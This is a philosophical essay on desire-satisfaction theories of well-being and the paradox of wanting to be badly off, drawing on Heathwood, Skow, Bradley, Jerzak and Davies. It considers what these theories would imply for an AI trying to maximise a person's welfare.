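On both representations, a medal from an AI is worth no more than no medal, so the AI has no reason to give one. But the two representations can lead to different advice. If the officials are likely to withhold medals from people who earn them, the casual runner has some reason not to earn one, since a cancelled desire is better for her than a frustrated one. The serious athlete has no such reason, because staying at home would frustrate her desire anyway.

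A third category of desire is a fairly large addition to the standard view, and not everyone thinks it is needed. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, examines the kind of case that led McDaniel and Bradley to it. Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. On the standard view, his earlier desire to eat is satisfied, and it would have been frustrated if he had gone to bed without eating. Both conclusions sound wrong.

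Shaw replies that "satisfied" has more than one sense here. It can mean that what Tom wanted is true, or that his state of wanting has a true content. It can also mean that the wanting ended in the normal way, as hunger does when someone eats until he is full. When Tom eats at his host's table, it is true that he eats, but his hunger can't end in the normal way because it has already ended. The standard view is correct about the first sense and our intuition about the last, so they don't contradict each other. Shaw allows that McDaniel and Bradley's account might still be useful for other puzzles.

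Suppose Derek wants to swim when the moon rises, but loses interest before then and doesn't swim. Farokhi Kakesh argues that his past desire is frustrated even though Derek himself isn't, and that this sounds odd only because we confuse the frustration of a desire with a person's feeling of frustration. Farokhi Kakesh adds that the lost desire gives Derek no reason to swim, so an AI that accepted this view wouldn't have to make him do it.

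These replies are fairly persuasive about hunger and moonlight swims, where the condition is that the person still has the desire. They are less helpful with the casual runner's medal, because her condition is that she earned it, and she may want medals on that condition all her life. A defender of the standard view has to find a content for her desire that is either true or false, and both obvious candidates in the table misdescribe her. Cancelling seems to explain her desire better, though it isn't needed for the athlete who wants to earn her medal.

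Letting an AI treat cancelled desires as harmless is risky. If I want ice cream later only on the condition that I still feel like it, an AI with no ice cream could take away my appetite and record no frustration. Shaw notes that a pill that erases hunger doesn't satisfy it, and quotes Wittgenstein's joke that otherwise a punch in the stomach could turn out to be what a hungry man had wanted. On McDaniel and Bradley's account, the pill doesn't satisfy the desire either, but it does keep the desire from being frustrated. To object to the pill, I need to care about which desires I have.

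### Preferences about preferences

Harry Frankfurt made such attitudes well known in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). His unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. The latter is a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires.

Such a person can prefer the drug and wish she didn't without contradicting herself, as Richard Jeffrey explained in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). In his version of decision theory, people rank propositions, which are ways that things might be. That a person prefers smoking to abstaining is one way things might be, so her ranking can include it. Jeffrey's smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but would prefer to have the opposite preference. Her preferences are consistent because the first compares two acts and the second compares two states of mind.

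Some invented numbers make the consistency easy to check:

| | She smokes | She abstains |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking | 5 | 2 |
| She prefers abstaining | 1 | 9 |

She now prefers smoking, so she is in the top row, where smoking is better than abstaining. If she preferred abstaining and acted on it, she would be at 9, which is better than her current position. Both of her preferences come from the same four numbers, so they can't contradict each other.

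She can prefer smoking without welcoming the preference that leads her to smoke, because the value of abstaining in the table depends on whether she has to fight a craving. People plausibly care about that. If only the act mattered to her, a preference would be worth as much as the act it led to, and she ought to welcome her preference for smoking.

An AI could let this smoker smoke, which gives 5, or stop her, which gives 2. It could also help her change her preference, which gives 9. She may care how her preference changes, and rank quitting by her own willpower above waking one morning with no craving. In that case, the AI also has to rank the possible histories of her preferences.

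Amartya Sen uses a similar idea in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he suggests ranking a person's possible rankings. Three actions can be ordered in six ways without ties, and what Sen calls a meta-ranking orders those six. One of the six may reflect the person's own welfare, another her interests apart from any sympathy for other people, and another her actual choices. The one she thinks morally best could be any of these or a different one. Sen's main concern is morality, but a climber who keeps taking the cable car and wishes she were keener on walking also has a meta-ranking. An AI that watched only her choices would conclude that she likes cable cars and miss her wish to be keener on walking.

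Economists have also connected these higher-order preferences with process values. *Preference over preferences* models a preference for a preference as wanting to behave as if one held it, so a person can value the act of willingly giving up one thing for another. A case in Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) seems to fit this well. You and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You tell him you are full and let him have it, and though you crave it all evening, you still prefer that he got it. If he had taken the slice himself, he would have eaten the same pizza, but you would not have given it to him.

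Second-order desires don't automatically outweigh the first-order desires they conflict with. Heathwood would count both, along with moral desires, altruistic desires and desires about other times. On a theory like his, a smoker's weak desire to be rid of her craving may count for less than the craving.

Frankfurt describes another case, closer to wanting frustration. A doctor who treats addicts thinks he would understand them better if he knew what it was like to want the drug. He wants to have the craving but not to take the drug, and he may want to be sure that he never takes it. If he gets his wish, he will have a desire that he wants to go unsatisfied. This is no more contradictory than the case of Jeffrey's smoker, because the doctor wants only this desire to be frustrated and doesn't mind if his others are satisfied. The same explanation wouldn't cover a wish that his desires go unsatisfied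 on the whole.

### Whether every choice satisfies some preference

All of this depends on describing what people prefer in more detail, such as "an unaided win" instead of "a win", or "abstaining without a craving" instead of "abstaining". But if we can add unlimited detail, it seems that we can describe any choice as satisfying a preference. If the climber takes the cable car on Tuesday and walks past it on Wednesday, we could say that she prefers cable cars on Tuesdays. If an account fits every possible choice, an AI can't use it to decide what to do.

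John Broome discusses this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice. Between mountaineering and visiting Rome, Maurice prefers Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Between Rome and staying home, he prefers staying home, because sightseeing bores him. But between staying home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly.

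Maurice's preferences among Rome, the mountains and staying at home appear to go in a circle. If they do, an AI that tried to give him the best of the three would fail, because he prefers another option to each of them. But Maurice can say that staying at home after turning down the mountains is different from staying at home after turning down Rome, because only the first is cowardly. If he counts these as separate options, his preferences don't go in a circle.

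But anyone can say this about any choice. If we describe each of Maurice's options together with the alternative he would turn down, his three choices involve six options and none comes up twice, so his preferences among them can't form a circle whatever he chooses. The rule against circular preferences would then rule out nothing.

Broome responds by limiting how finely we may describe outcomes. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to care about cowardice, Maurice has two different ways of staying at home, and his preferences are consistent. Otherwise, he has only one, and his preferences are circular.

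This works, but it creates a serious problem for a desire theory. Somebody has to decide which differences it is rational to care about, and the person's desires can't settle that. A theory like Heathwood's counts desires without judging whether they are rational, and it would have to give that up to include Broome's limit.

The drawback is especially serious for process values, because many of them look arbitrary from the outside. Someone might want to win at chess without ever moving her queen. That might seem irrational, as might refusing to carry a golf ball to the hole. A judge who didn't see the point of games could discard most of what Suits describes and most of what Bradford counts as achievement.

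A desire theorist could adopt a weaker limit and treat outcomes as different only where the person cares about the difference. This requires no judgment about whether she ought to care. The account can still be tested, provided that the AI settles on a ranking before it sees what she chooses. The chess player's numbers imply that she will accept coaching that raises her chance of winning to 0.7 and refuse coaching that raises it only to 0.55. If she refuses both, the AI had the wrong numbers, and it shouldn't explain away her refusal by supposing that she especially dislikes the number 0.7.

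For this to work, "caring" has to mean more than being disposed to choose. Heathwood discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, for no further reason. If that disposition is enough for a desire, practically everything people do on purpose will satisfy one. Heathwood argues that the only desires relevant to wellbeing are those in a stronger sense, where the person is genuinely attracted to the thing. He also describes a smoker who resists his cravings for a month. At every moment the smoker does what he most wants to do in the behavioural sense, but the month is miserable. On a theory that counts only genuine attraction, someone can do what they choose all month and still be doing badly.

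This restriction gives the theory content again without grading desires as rational or irrational, so it seems a better choice than Broome's for anyone who wants to avoid such grading. However, an AI can't learn what it needs from choices alone, because the radio man and a music lover may turn on the same radios. The theory also has some strange implications. If someone is genuinely attracted to riding cable cars on Tuesdays and to walking on Wednesdays, then that is what is good for her, and the AI should plan her week accordingly.

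## The contradiction in wanting to be badly off

The desire-satisfaction theory puts no limit on what a person can want, so it can accommodate a taste for cable cars on Tuesdays. A desire to be badly off is harder to accommodate because, on this theory, how well off someone is depends partly on whether that desire is satisfied, which in turn depends on how well off he is.

Philosophers at first treated people who want to be badly off as a counterexample to the view that getting what you want is good for you, because a man who gets that wish doesn't seem to have gained much. Feldman (2004), in *Pleasure and the good life*, a defence of the hedonist view that a good life is a pleasant one, seems to have been the first to point out in print that there may also be a contradiction. Heathwood discussed it the following year, crediting Feldman and Kris McDaniel with bringing it to his attention.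 Bradley (2007) then argued in *A paradox for some theories of welfare* that it affects several other theories too.

### A man who gets the misery he wants

Wanting to be badly off doesn't always lead to a contradiction, as the case of the guilty man with the arduous, boring job shows. Heathwood accepts that satisfying this man's desire to be badly off is good for him in itself, since the theory implies this about every basic desire. But the job frustrates many of his other desires. Heathwood argues that being bored is wanting to be doing something else, so a boring day is full of frustrated desires. He thinks the same is true of finding a task arduous.

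Suppose that at some moment in the working day the man wants to do something more interesting (intensity 8), to rest (6) and to do work that matters (4). The job frustrates all three desires, which contributes −18 to his welfare. He also wants to be badly off (10). If that desire is satisfied, his welfare level is −18 + 10 = −8. This is below zero, so he is badly off, as he wanted.

Without the desire he would be at −18, so he is better off with it. But satisfying it could never lift him to zero or above, because he would then no longer be badly off and the desire would no longer be satisfied. Heathwood therefore calls the desire necessarily defective, all things considered. The man is not a counterexample to the desire theory, because the desire theorist can agree with everyone else that his life is going badly even though he has what he most wanted.

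Heathwood's claim about arduous work is less obvious than his claim about boredom, because the climber wants her route to be arduous. Her falls frustrate some of her desires, but her climb satisfies others that outweigh them. The man has only one satisfied desire against a whole day of frustrated ones.

### How the contradiction arises

Now suppose the man's other desires are only slightly frustrated. In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow (2009) imagines someone who wants a cold beer, some salty peanuts and warm weather, and who gets little of what he wants. These desires alone give him a welfare level of −6. His only other desire, with an intensity of 10, is to be badly off at that moment.

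This last desire must be either satisfied or frustrated:

- If it is satisfied, his welfare level is −6 + 10 = 4. He is then not badly off, so the desire is frustrated.
- If it is frustrated, his welfare level is −6 − 10 = −16. He is then badly off, so the desire is satisfied.

Each answer leads to its opposite, so the theory implies that he is badly off if and only if he is not, which is the paradox of desire.

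Skow compares this to negative feedback. An electric buzzer works similarly, because closing the circuit powers a magnet that opens it again. The buzzer can switch back and forth because each change takes time, but the man must have one welfare level at a given moment.

In a similar example from Bradley, Epimenides has a desire of intensity 5 for an apple, which he doesn't get, and a desire of intensity 10 for his life to go badly. His life is worth 5 if the second desire is satisfied and −15 if it is frustrated. Bradley uses only two desires to keep the sums easy, and notes that Epimenides could have many more as long as they balanced out. In Heathwood's simplest version, a person hates himself so much that he wants only to be badly off.

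### When it arises

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let $F$ be the net score of all the person's other desires, and let $d$ be the intensity of his desire to be badly off. His welfare level is $F + d$ if the desire is satisfied and $F - d$ if it is frustrated. It is satisfied only when his welfare level is below zero, so there are three possibilities:

$$F < -d: \quad \text{the desire is satisfied, and } W = F + d$$

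$$F \geq d: \quad \text{the desire is frustrated, and } W = F - d$$

$$-d \leq F < d: \quad \text{contradiction}$$

With $d$ at 10, the rule gives these results:

| Net score of his other desires | Welfare if the desire is satisfied | Welfare if it is frustrated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −18 (the guilty worker) | −8 | −28 | Satisfied, and he is badly off |
| −6 (Skow's example) | 4 | −16 | Contradiction |
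| 0 (no other desires) | 10 | −10 | Contradiction |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | Frustrated, and he is not badly off |

The last row is another of Skow's examples. A man wants salty peanuts with an intensity of 20 and wants to be badly off with an intensity of 10. He has tried and failed to resist the peanuts, and is eating them. His desire to be badly off is frustrated and his welfare level is 10, with no contradiction. But his craving fades as he eats. When it reaches 10, his welfare level is zero, which is still not badly off. When it falls to 9, his welfare level would be −1 if his desire to be badly off were frustrated and 19 if it were satisfied, and neither is consistent.

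The contradiction therefore arises only when a life is fairly close to the line between good and bad, but how close depends on how strongly the person wants to be badly off. Someone who wants it faintly, with an intensity of 1, avoids the contradiction unless his other desires almost exactly cancel out. If he wants it more than everything else put together, the contradiction is unavoidable.

The goal of making people's welfare as high as possible therefore fails the verdict condition, which requires a coherent goal to give a definite answer in every situation. Suppose an AI with this goal could make the guilty worker's job a little less dull, so that his other desires came to −6 instead of −18. The theory gives no consistent welfare level for him after this apparent improvement, so the AI has nothing to compare with the −8 he has now.

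The AI would not have this difficulty if it could make his life much better. If it raised the score of his other desires to 15, his welfare level would be 5, and his desire to be badly off would be frustrated. A very capable AI might often manage this, so the contradiction may be a bigger problem for a moderately helpful AI than for a very powerful one. The man would presumably object, but on this theory the 10 points he loses already account for his objection.

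Wanting to be well off, which is surely more common, causes the opposite problem. Skow points out that if this is someone's only desire, we can consistently suppose either that it is satisfied and he is well off, or that it is frustrated and he is badly off. The same happens with Skow's earlier numbers. If a person's other desires come to −6 and he wants to be well off with an intensity of 10, his well-being is 4 if that desire is satisfied and −16 if it is frustrated. Both answers are consistent, and the theory doesn't determine which is correct.

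Skow doesn't think a desire theorist must assign this person a welfare level, and suggests there may be no fact about how well off the person is. But Skow adds that someone who combined the theory with a standard form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, would have to assign one. An AI that maximised welfare would have to do the same.

### Whether anyone could be like this

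Skow sets out the case against the desire-satisfaction theory as an argument with two premises:

- Someone could have the set of desires in his example, including the desire to be badly off.
- If the theory is true, nobody could have that set of desires.

It follows that the theory is false. Deriving the contradiction supports the second premise, so anyone who wants to keep the theory unchanged has to deny that such a person is possible. One way is to accept psychological egoism, the view that the only thing people want for its own sake is their own good, but Skow rejects egoism.

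As an example of someone who wants to be badly off, Skow describes a man sitting in a bar, full of self-loathing. The man knows enough philosophy to understand what a theory of welfare is supposed to explain, but he has no idea which theory is correct or how to lower his own welfare. He is still certain that he wants it to be below zero, and not because he thinks he deserves punishment. Skow thinks it is somewhat strained to insist that this man doesn't want to be badly off.

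Bradley describes someone more admirable, Jeff, who has done some very bad things but has a strong, if intermittent, sense of justice. When he reflects on what he has done, he wants his life to go badly. We might think better of him for this than if he still wanted a satisfied life. We might even say that it is rational for him to want this, though not that it is in his interest.

A desire theorist could reply that Jeff's desire doesn't count, because he wants a bad life only for the sake of justice and the theory counts only things people want for their own sake. Bradley answers that the same problem then arises for Jeff's desire for justice. Suppose his other desires contribute −6 to his welfare, he wants justice with an intensity of 10, and justice requires that he be badly off. If he is badly off, justice is done and his desire for it is satisfied, so his welfare is 4 and he is not badly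 off.

This works only if justice requires Jeff's life to be bad overall. If it requires only that he spend ten years in a dull job, he can serve them and have his desire satisfied, however well his life goes overall. Many people who want to atone probably want something like that. The man in the bar is the better example for Bradley's purposes, because he wants to be badly off for its own sake.

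Denying that people can want to be badly off also has odd results in the peanut case. At the start, the man wants to be badly off and there is no contradiction, so there seems to be no reason to deny that he has this desire. Once his craving drops below 10, on this view, he can no longer want to be badly off. He must suddenly want something else, such as for none of his desires for things like peanuts to be satisfied. From his point of view, though, the only change is that he is less keen on peanuts.

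Skow says that how much this contradiction matters depends on one's views about the mind. A desire theorist can avoid it by denying that anyone ever wants to be badly off, even when the desire would lead to no contradiction. But then the guilty worker doesn't want to be badly off either, and the theorist must give up Heathwood's account of him, in which this desire is satisfied and slightly improves his life. The theorist would also need to rule out some combinations of desires held by two different people. Skow prefers to accept that people with such desires are possible and to revise the theory so that desires can be satisfied to a greater or lesser degree.

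### Whether the puzzle is everyone's

Heathwood replies that the contradiction is no more a problem for desire theorists than for anyone else, because a similar one arises without assuming any theory of welfare. Suppose a person's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied. If this desire is satisfied, then one of his desires is satisfied, which he didn't want, so it isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, then none of his desires are, which is what he wanted, so it is satisfied.

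He also gives a numerical version, in which someone wants his satisfied desires to weigh less than his frustrated ones. This desire has an intensity of 10, and his other desires come to −6. As in Skow's example, the balance is 4 if this desire is satisfied and −16 if it isn't. But this person's desire is about the balance of his desires, whether or not that balance affects how well his life is going, so a hedonist has to explain this case too. Heathwood concludes that whatever solves this more basic puzzle will also solve the one about welfare.

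He suggests two possible solutions without settling on either. It may be impossible to have just one desire, or the contradiction may prove that nobody can want none of his desires to be satisfied. The first solution doesn't seem to help much. If the person also wants a beer and doesn't get it, his desire for none of his desires to be satisfied is still satisfied if and only if it isn't. The person avoids the contradiction only if he gets the beer, or if he really wants all of his *other* desires to go unsatisfied.

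Heathwood's version of the puzzle matters for AI because preference matching need not involve a theory of welfare. Suppose an AI adds up a person's satisfied preferences and subtracts the frustrated ones, and the person wants the total to be negative. The total may then have no consistent value, whether or not the AI's designers think it measures how well the person's life is going.

Bradley is not convinced that everyone has the same problem. Suppose we solve Heathwood's more basic puzzle by saying that a person sometimes can't want his desires to be mostly frustrated. If the desire-satisfaction theory is true, having one's desires mostly frustrated is the same thing as having one's life go badly, so a person sometimes can't want his life to go badly either. But wanting one's life to go badly doesn't seem paradoxical. Only desire theorists have to say that it is, and Bradley counts this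 against their theory.

A hedonist works out the welfare of the man in the bar from his pleasures and pains. If these come to −6, he is badly off and his desire is satisfied, but satisfying it doesn't change the total. If the man instead wanted his desires to be mostly frustrated, that would be a puzzle for everybody, but a hedonist could still work out how well off he was. A desire theorist couldn't, because on that theory his welfare depends on the answer to the puzzle. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, agrees that the Epimenides example is not a paradox for theories that don't base welfare on a person's attitudes, though he constructs another that puzzles hedonists as well.

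Bradley therefore seems right that the desire-satisfaction theory has an extra disadvantage, though it is unclear how serious it is. Part of his complaint is that desire theorists use their own theory to decide which desires are possible. Skow is unsure that this is a serious fault, because he doubts that anyone can decide which desires are possible without relying on other philosophical views. A desire theorist might likewise say that the Epimenides story seems possible only to people who haven't yet accepted the theory.

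### Which other theories are affected

Bradley shows that the contradiction can affect desire theories and any other theory on which a person's welfare depends both on his attitudes and on whether what they are about is true. He calls these correspondence theories.

The theories that face this contradiction include those on which achievement or completing projects makes a life better. A person might adopt the project of making his own life go badly, and in some cases he would complete it if and only if he didn't. The contradiction also affects theories on which true beliefs or knowledge make a life better. In some cases, someone who believes that his life is going badly would be right if and only if he was wrong. Bradley points out that true belief only needs to be part of a good life for the contradiction to arise, though nobody thinks it is the whole of one.

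Feldman, who found the contradiction in desire theories, also formulated a version of hedonism that has one. In truth-adjusted hedonism, the value of a pleasure depends on whether the thing a person is pleased about is true. Pleasure at having climbed a mountain is worth more if you really climbed it. Bradley supposes that a pleasure counts double when the thing it is about is true. Epimenides takes pleasure, to degree 10, in the fact that his life is a bad one, and he also has a pain worth −15. If his life is bad, the pleasure is worth 20 and his life is worth 5 overall, which makes it good. If his life is good, the pleasure is worth only 10 and his life is worth −5 overall, which makes it bad.

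The rule for desires extends to all of these theories. Suppose an attitude adds $a$ to a person's welfare if his life is going badly and $b$ if it isn't, and let $F$ now be the value of everything else in his life. A contradiction arises when $F$ is at least $-a$ but less than $-b$. The table assumes that the attitude has strength 10 and, in the third row, that a false belief is worth nothing.

| Theory | Attitude to his life going badly | Worth if true | Worth if false | Contradiction when the rest of his life is worth |
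|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire satisfaction | He wants it | 10 | −10 | −10 up to 10 |
| Truth-adjusted hedonism | He is pleased about it | 20 | 10 | −20 up to −10 |
| True belief | He believes it | 10 | 0 | −10 up to 0 |
| Simple hedonism | He is pleased about it | 10 | 10 | Never |

Desire theories have the widest range because they count frustrated desires as bad, not just as worth nothing. Simple hedonism has no range because a pleasure is worth the same whether or not its object is true.

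A theory based on informed desires avoids the contradiction only if fully informed people never want to be badly off. Skow allows that this may be true, but Jeff's wish for justice came from thinking clearly about what he had done, and more information might strengthen it.

Simple hedonism avoids the contradiction but has trouble with the experience machine. If only pleasure matters, the climber in the tank is doing as well as she would be on the mountain, provided she enjoys it as much. In *Well-being and death*, Bradley (2009) defends the view that pleasure makes a life go well, rather than achievement or the satisfaction of desire. But in his earlier paper he allows that someone might reasonably choose a correspondence theory instead. If it is important enough to deny that life in the tank is terrifically good, and only a correspondence theory can explain why it isn't, it may be worth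 accepting that a person with a mediocre life can't want his life to go badly.

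## Proposed ways out of the contradiction

Desire theorists who don't want to become hedonists can avoid the contradiction in several ways. They can deny that anyone wants to be badly off, leave that desire out of the sum, or score it differently. They can also keep the theory and change the logic. Skow's example is a good test for all of these. A man's other desires add up to −6, and he wants to be badly off with an intensity of 10. Under the simple theory, his welfare is 4 if he gets his wish and −16 if he doesn't. Both results are inconsistent, because at 4 he isn't badly off and at −16 he is.

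### Denying that anyone has the desire

Skow accepts that people can want to be badly off, but he sets out what he thinks is the best case for denying it. It relies on an account of desire taken roughly from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On this account, a desire divides possible worlds into those the person wants and those he doesn't, and he is somewhat moved to do whatever he believes would bring about a wanted one. Someone who wants a beer can easily make this division. But suppose someone claims to desire that this very desire go unsatisfied. If he puts a world among the wanted ones, the desire is satisfied there, so the world belongs among the unwanted ones. If he puts it among the unwanted ones, the desire is unsatisfied there, which is what he wants, so it belongs among the wanted ones. No consistent division exists, so nobody has this desire. A man might sincerely believe he had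 it, perhaps because he had paid a hypnotist to implant it, but he would be wrong.

A desire theorist can say the same about the man at −6. If his situation counts as wanted, his welfare is 4 and he isn't badly off. If it counts as unwanted, his welfare is −16 and he is badly off, as he wanted.

The theorist then has to say what the man does want, because he may be working hard to make his life worse. Skow thinks some other desire will always fit the man's behaviour. If everything he does frustrates an ordinary desire, perhaps he wants his ordinary desires to go unsatisfied. If he avoids learning anything because he believes that knowledge makes a life better, perhaps he wants to be ignorant.

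Jerzak (2018), in *Paradoxical Desires*, gives a reason to doubt that these substitutes will always work. He imagines Mal, whose strongest desire is that Ben not get whatever Ben most wants. She swats away the things he reaches for and destroys his job applications. A desire that Ben not have ice cream could explain what Mal does while he wants ice cream, but it wouldn't predict what she does when he starts wanting macaroons. To explain her behaviour, we have to say she has a desire about whether Ben's desire is satisfied.

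The self-loathing man could behave similarly. Suppose he avoids learning while he believes knowledge makes a life better. When a book persuades him that pleasure does instead, he goes back to the library and gives up wine. A desire to be badly off explains this change, which a desire for ignorance can't explain.

Jerzak then supposes that Ben, who is fond of Mal, comes to want above all that Mal get whatever she most wants. If Mal gets what she wants, Ben doesn't get what he wants. But he wanted only for her to get what she wants, so she doesn't get it. If she doesn't get what she wants, Ben gets what he wants, which means that she does get it. This contradiction doesn't depend on any theory of welfare.

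Someone who denies that the case is possible has to say either that Mal loses her desire when Ben changes his, although nothing about her has changed, or that Ben can't form his desire because of what Mal wants. Philosophers often accept that what a person thinks can depend on facts outside her. What I believe about arthritis, for example, depends partly on what doctors mean by the word, because I defer to them about it. Jerzak sees no similar explanation for Mal and Ben, who know each other and fully understand what a desire is. Denying the desire avoids the contradiction, but seems to leave some fairly ordinary malice and self-hatred unexplained.

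### Leaving the desire out of the sum

A desire theorist can instead accept that the man wants to be badly off but say that this desire doesn't affect his welfare. His welfare is then −6, so he is badly off, as he wanted. There is no contradiction, because getting his wish doesn't raise his welfare. However, it is difficult to find a reason for ignoring this desire that doesn't also apply to desires that ought to count.

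One proposal is to count only first-order desires, which are desires about things other than one's own desires. Bradley objects with the case of a smoker who wants to be rid of her desire to smoke. If she loses the craving, a desire theorist should say her life has gone better, but this proposal doesn't count the desire she has satisfied. He also imagines someone who reads a lot of Epicurus, the ancient Greek philosopher who recommended a life of few desires. She gets rid of most of her first-order desires, regrets it, and wants some back. Getting them back should benefit her too.

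The proposal may not even cover the man at −6. As Bradley points out, someone who has never heard of the desire theory may want his life to go badly without having a view about his desires. A narrower rule that ignored only desires about one's own welfare level would cover him and not the smoker. But it would not cover a person who wants the balance of his desires to be negative, and Bradley would presumably call it ad hoc, as he does any exclusion whose only justification is avoiding the contradiction.

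Another proposal bans desires about one's whole life. It adapts a principle that Bertrand Russell used against similar paradoxes in logic, which is that nothing that involves all of a collection can be a member of it. Bradley answers with a man who lives for two days and has one desire on each:

- On Tuesday, he wants his life not to go well on Wednesday.
- On Wednesday, he wants his life to have gone well on Tuesday.

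Suppose his Tuesday desire is satisfied. Then Wednesday doesn't go well, and Tuesday does, because that is his only desire that day. But then his Wednesday desire is frustrated, so Tuesday doesn't go well. Now suppose his Tuesday desire is frustrated. Then Tuesday doesn't go well and Wednesday does. But then his Wednesday desire is satisfied, so Tuesday goes well. Both cases lead to a contradiction, even though neither desire is about his whole life.

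This example would not be a problem for a theory that counts a desire only if the person gets what he wants while he still wants it, because each of the two desires occurs on one day and is about the other. Skow's example would still be a problem, because the man in it wants to be badly off right now. The ban on desires about a whole life doesn't exclude his desire either.

A desire theorist might also count only desires for things worth wanting, and say that a bad life isn't one of them. Bradley replies that the theorist would need an account of which things are worth wanting, and that a plausible account might not exclude a bad life, since Jeff, the wrongdoer with a sense of justice, seems admirable for wanting one. The restriction doesn't help theories on which true beliefs make a life better, because a belief is worth having at least partly because it's true. Whether it's worth believing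 that one's life is going badly would then depend on whether one's life is going badly, and the contradiction would return.

Heathwood objects more generally that excellence and achievement are separate from welfare. He discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants only to count blades of grass. His life has little excellence or achievement in it, but Heathwood thinks we would probably harm him by stopping him. He makes a similar point about two brothers in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the elevator music and the other enjoying Mozart through headphones. If they want their music equally strongly and enjoy it equally, it is hard to see why the one with worse taste should be worse off.

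This proposal would also require someone to judge which desires are worthy, and a strict judge might reject a climber's desire for a hard route. A desire theorist who adopted the proposal would give up much of the theory's appeal to handle one unusual desire.

### Counting what people judge to be good for them

The philosopher Dale Dorsey bases welfare on a person's judgements about what is good for him, rather than on what he wants. Davies shows how this avoids the original contradiction. Suppose Epimenides judges that both things he wanted, an apple and a life that goes badly for him, would be good for him. Dorsey counts only coherent judgements, and it is incoherent to judge that a life that goes badly for you is good for you. Epimenides' judgement about his life therefore doesn't count, and going without the apple leaves his welfare at −5.

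The theory can also exclude the self-loathing man's wish to be badly off, since he never claims that being badly off would be good for him.

Davies then gives a case that brings back a contradiction. Over his life, Pythagoras has had exactly nine of his judgements about what is good for him satisfied and the rest frustrated, and together these balance out to zero. But he has one more such judgement, that fewer than ten should be satisfied, because he dislikes the number ten for its own sake. If this last judgement is satisfied, it is the tenth, so it isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, only nine are, so it is. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether his life was good, bad or neutral overall. A desire theory has the same problem with someone who wants fewer than ten of his desires to be satisfied.

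Dorsey could try to dismiss this judgement as incoherent too, since his theory requires a person's judgements about the same thing to be consistent. Davies illustrates this requirement with someone who judges it good to eat Julia Child's recipes and bad to eat French food. Child's recipes are French, so that person has to change one of the two judgements. But someone who judges it good to have each of two cakes, and can afford only one, has no reason to change either judgement. Davies thinks Pythagoras is more like the cake buyer, unlucky rather than mistaken about what he values, because with only eight other judgements satisfied he could have had this one satisfied as well.

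Dorsey also requires that a judgement survive full consideration of what the thing judged might be like. This would rule out a superstition that the number ten causes bad luck. But Pythagoras has outgrown the superstition and still thinks ten should be avoided for its own sake. Nobody can correct him by saying that exceeding ten isn't bad, because on Dorsey's theory his own judgements determine whether it is bad for him.

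A stricter theory might count only values that a person can fulfil together. Davies considers this as one reading of a theory by Valerie Tiberius, and agrees that it would exclude the judgement about ten. But suppose someone values being a chef and also values being an accountant, and becomes a chef. On the stricter theory, she loses nothing by giving up accountancy, because she couldn't have done both. Davies finds this implausible, since she loses something either way, which is why such a choice is hard.

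For an AI looking after Pythagoras, the theory fails to give an answer only when exactly nine of his judgements, other than the one about ten, are satisfied. If eight are satisfied, the one about ten is too, and if ten are satisfied, it isn't. But an AI that improves his life one step at a time will have to pass through nine.

### Letting satisfaction come in degrees

Skow's own solution counts the desire but allows it to be partly satisfied. He measures satisfaction on a scale from −1 (completely frustrated) to 1 (completely satisfied). A desire's contribution is its intensity multiplied by its degree of satisfaction, so a desire of intensity 10 satisfied to degree 0.3 contributes 3.

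How far the man's wish to be badly off is satisfied depends on how badly off he is. To keep things simple at first, Skow assumes that nobody's welfare can go above some number $M$ or below $-M$. The wish is completely satisfied at $-M$ and completely frustrated at $M$. In between, Skow draws a straight line, so that the degree of satisfaction $s$ at welfare level $W$ is

$$s = -\frac{W}{M}$$

The man's other desires contribute −6, and his wish to be badly off contributes $10s$. His welfare level therefore has to satisfy

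$$W = -6 + 10\left(-\frac{W}{M}\right)$$

and the solution is

$$W = -\frac{6M}{M+10}, \qquad s = \frac{6}{M+10}$$

If $M$ is 20, his welfare level is −120/30 = −4, and his wish is satisfied to degree 6/30 = 0.2. These values are consistent because −6 + 10 × 0.2 = −4. Partly getting his wish makes him 2 points better off than not getting it at all, but he is still badly off.

We can also approach this answer by guessing his welfare level, working out how far his wish would be satisfied at that level, and using the result as the next guess:

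| Guess at his welfare | Degree to which his wish is satisfied | Welfare this gives him |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 |
| −6 | 0.3 | −3 |
| −3 | 0.15 | −4.5 |
| −4.5 | 0.225 | −3.75 |
| −4 | 0.2 | −4 |

Each result is half as far from −4 as the one before, so the guesses settle at −4. On the simple theory, the same procedure never settles. A guess of 0 leads to −16, and the results then alternate between 4 and −16 forever.

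The straight line and the limit $M$ are both unrealistic, but Skow shows that the solution requires only that the degree of satisfaction change continuously with welfare. His wish can add or subtract at most 10, so the calculation always gives a result between −16 and 4. If we guess that his welfare is −17, the result must be higher than the guess, and if we guess 5, it must be lower. The result changes continuously as the guess rises from −17 to 5, so the two must be equal at some point. They are equal at only one point, because the result never rises as the guess rises.

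An AI might still have trouble finding the consistent answer by repeated guessing. Suppose the wish is completely satisfied at −2 or below, completely frustrated at 2 or above, and changes steadily in between. The consistent answer is then −1, with the wish satisfied to degree 0.5. But starting from 0, the procedure gives −6, then 4, then −16, and then keeps alternating between 4 and −16. The AI would have to solve the equation in some other way, such as by narrowing the range that contains the point where the guess equals the result.

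The main weakness of this solution is that how badly off the man is depends on which line we use, and Skow has no general theory of how far a desire is satisfied in a given situation. The man is at −4 on the straight line with $M$ at 20, at about −5.5 if $M$ is 100, and at −1 on the steeper line. If his wish changes from satisfied to frustrated at zero, he is always between −6 and 0, so we at least know that he is badly off. Skow gives the example of wanting to run a marathon in three hours and finishing in 3:01. That desire seems partly satisfied, but it is hard to say how much, or how slow the runner would have to be before her time counted against her.

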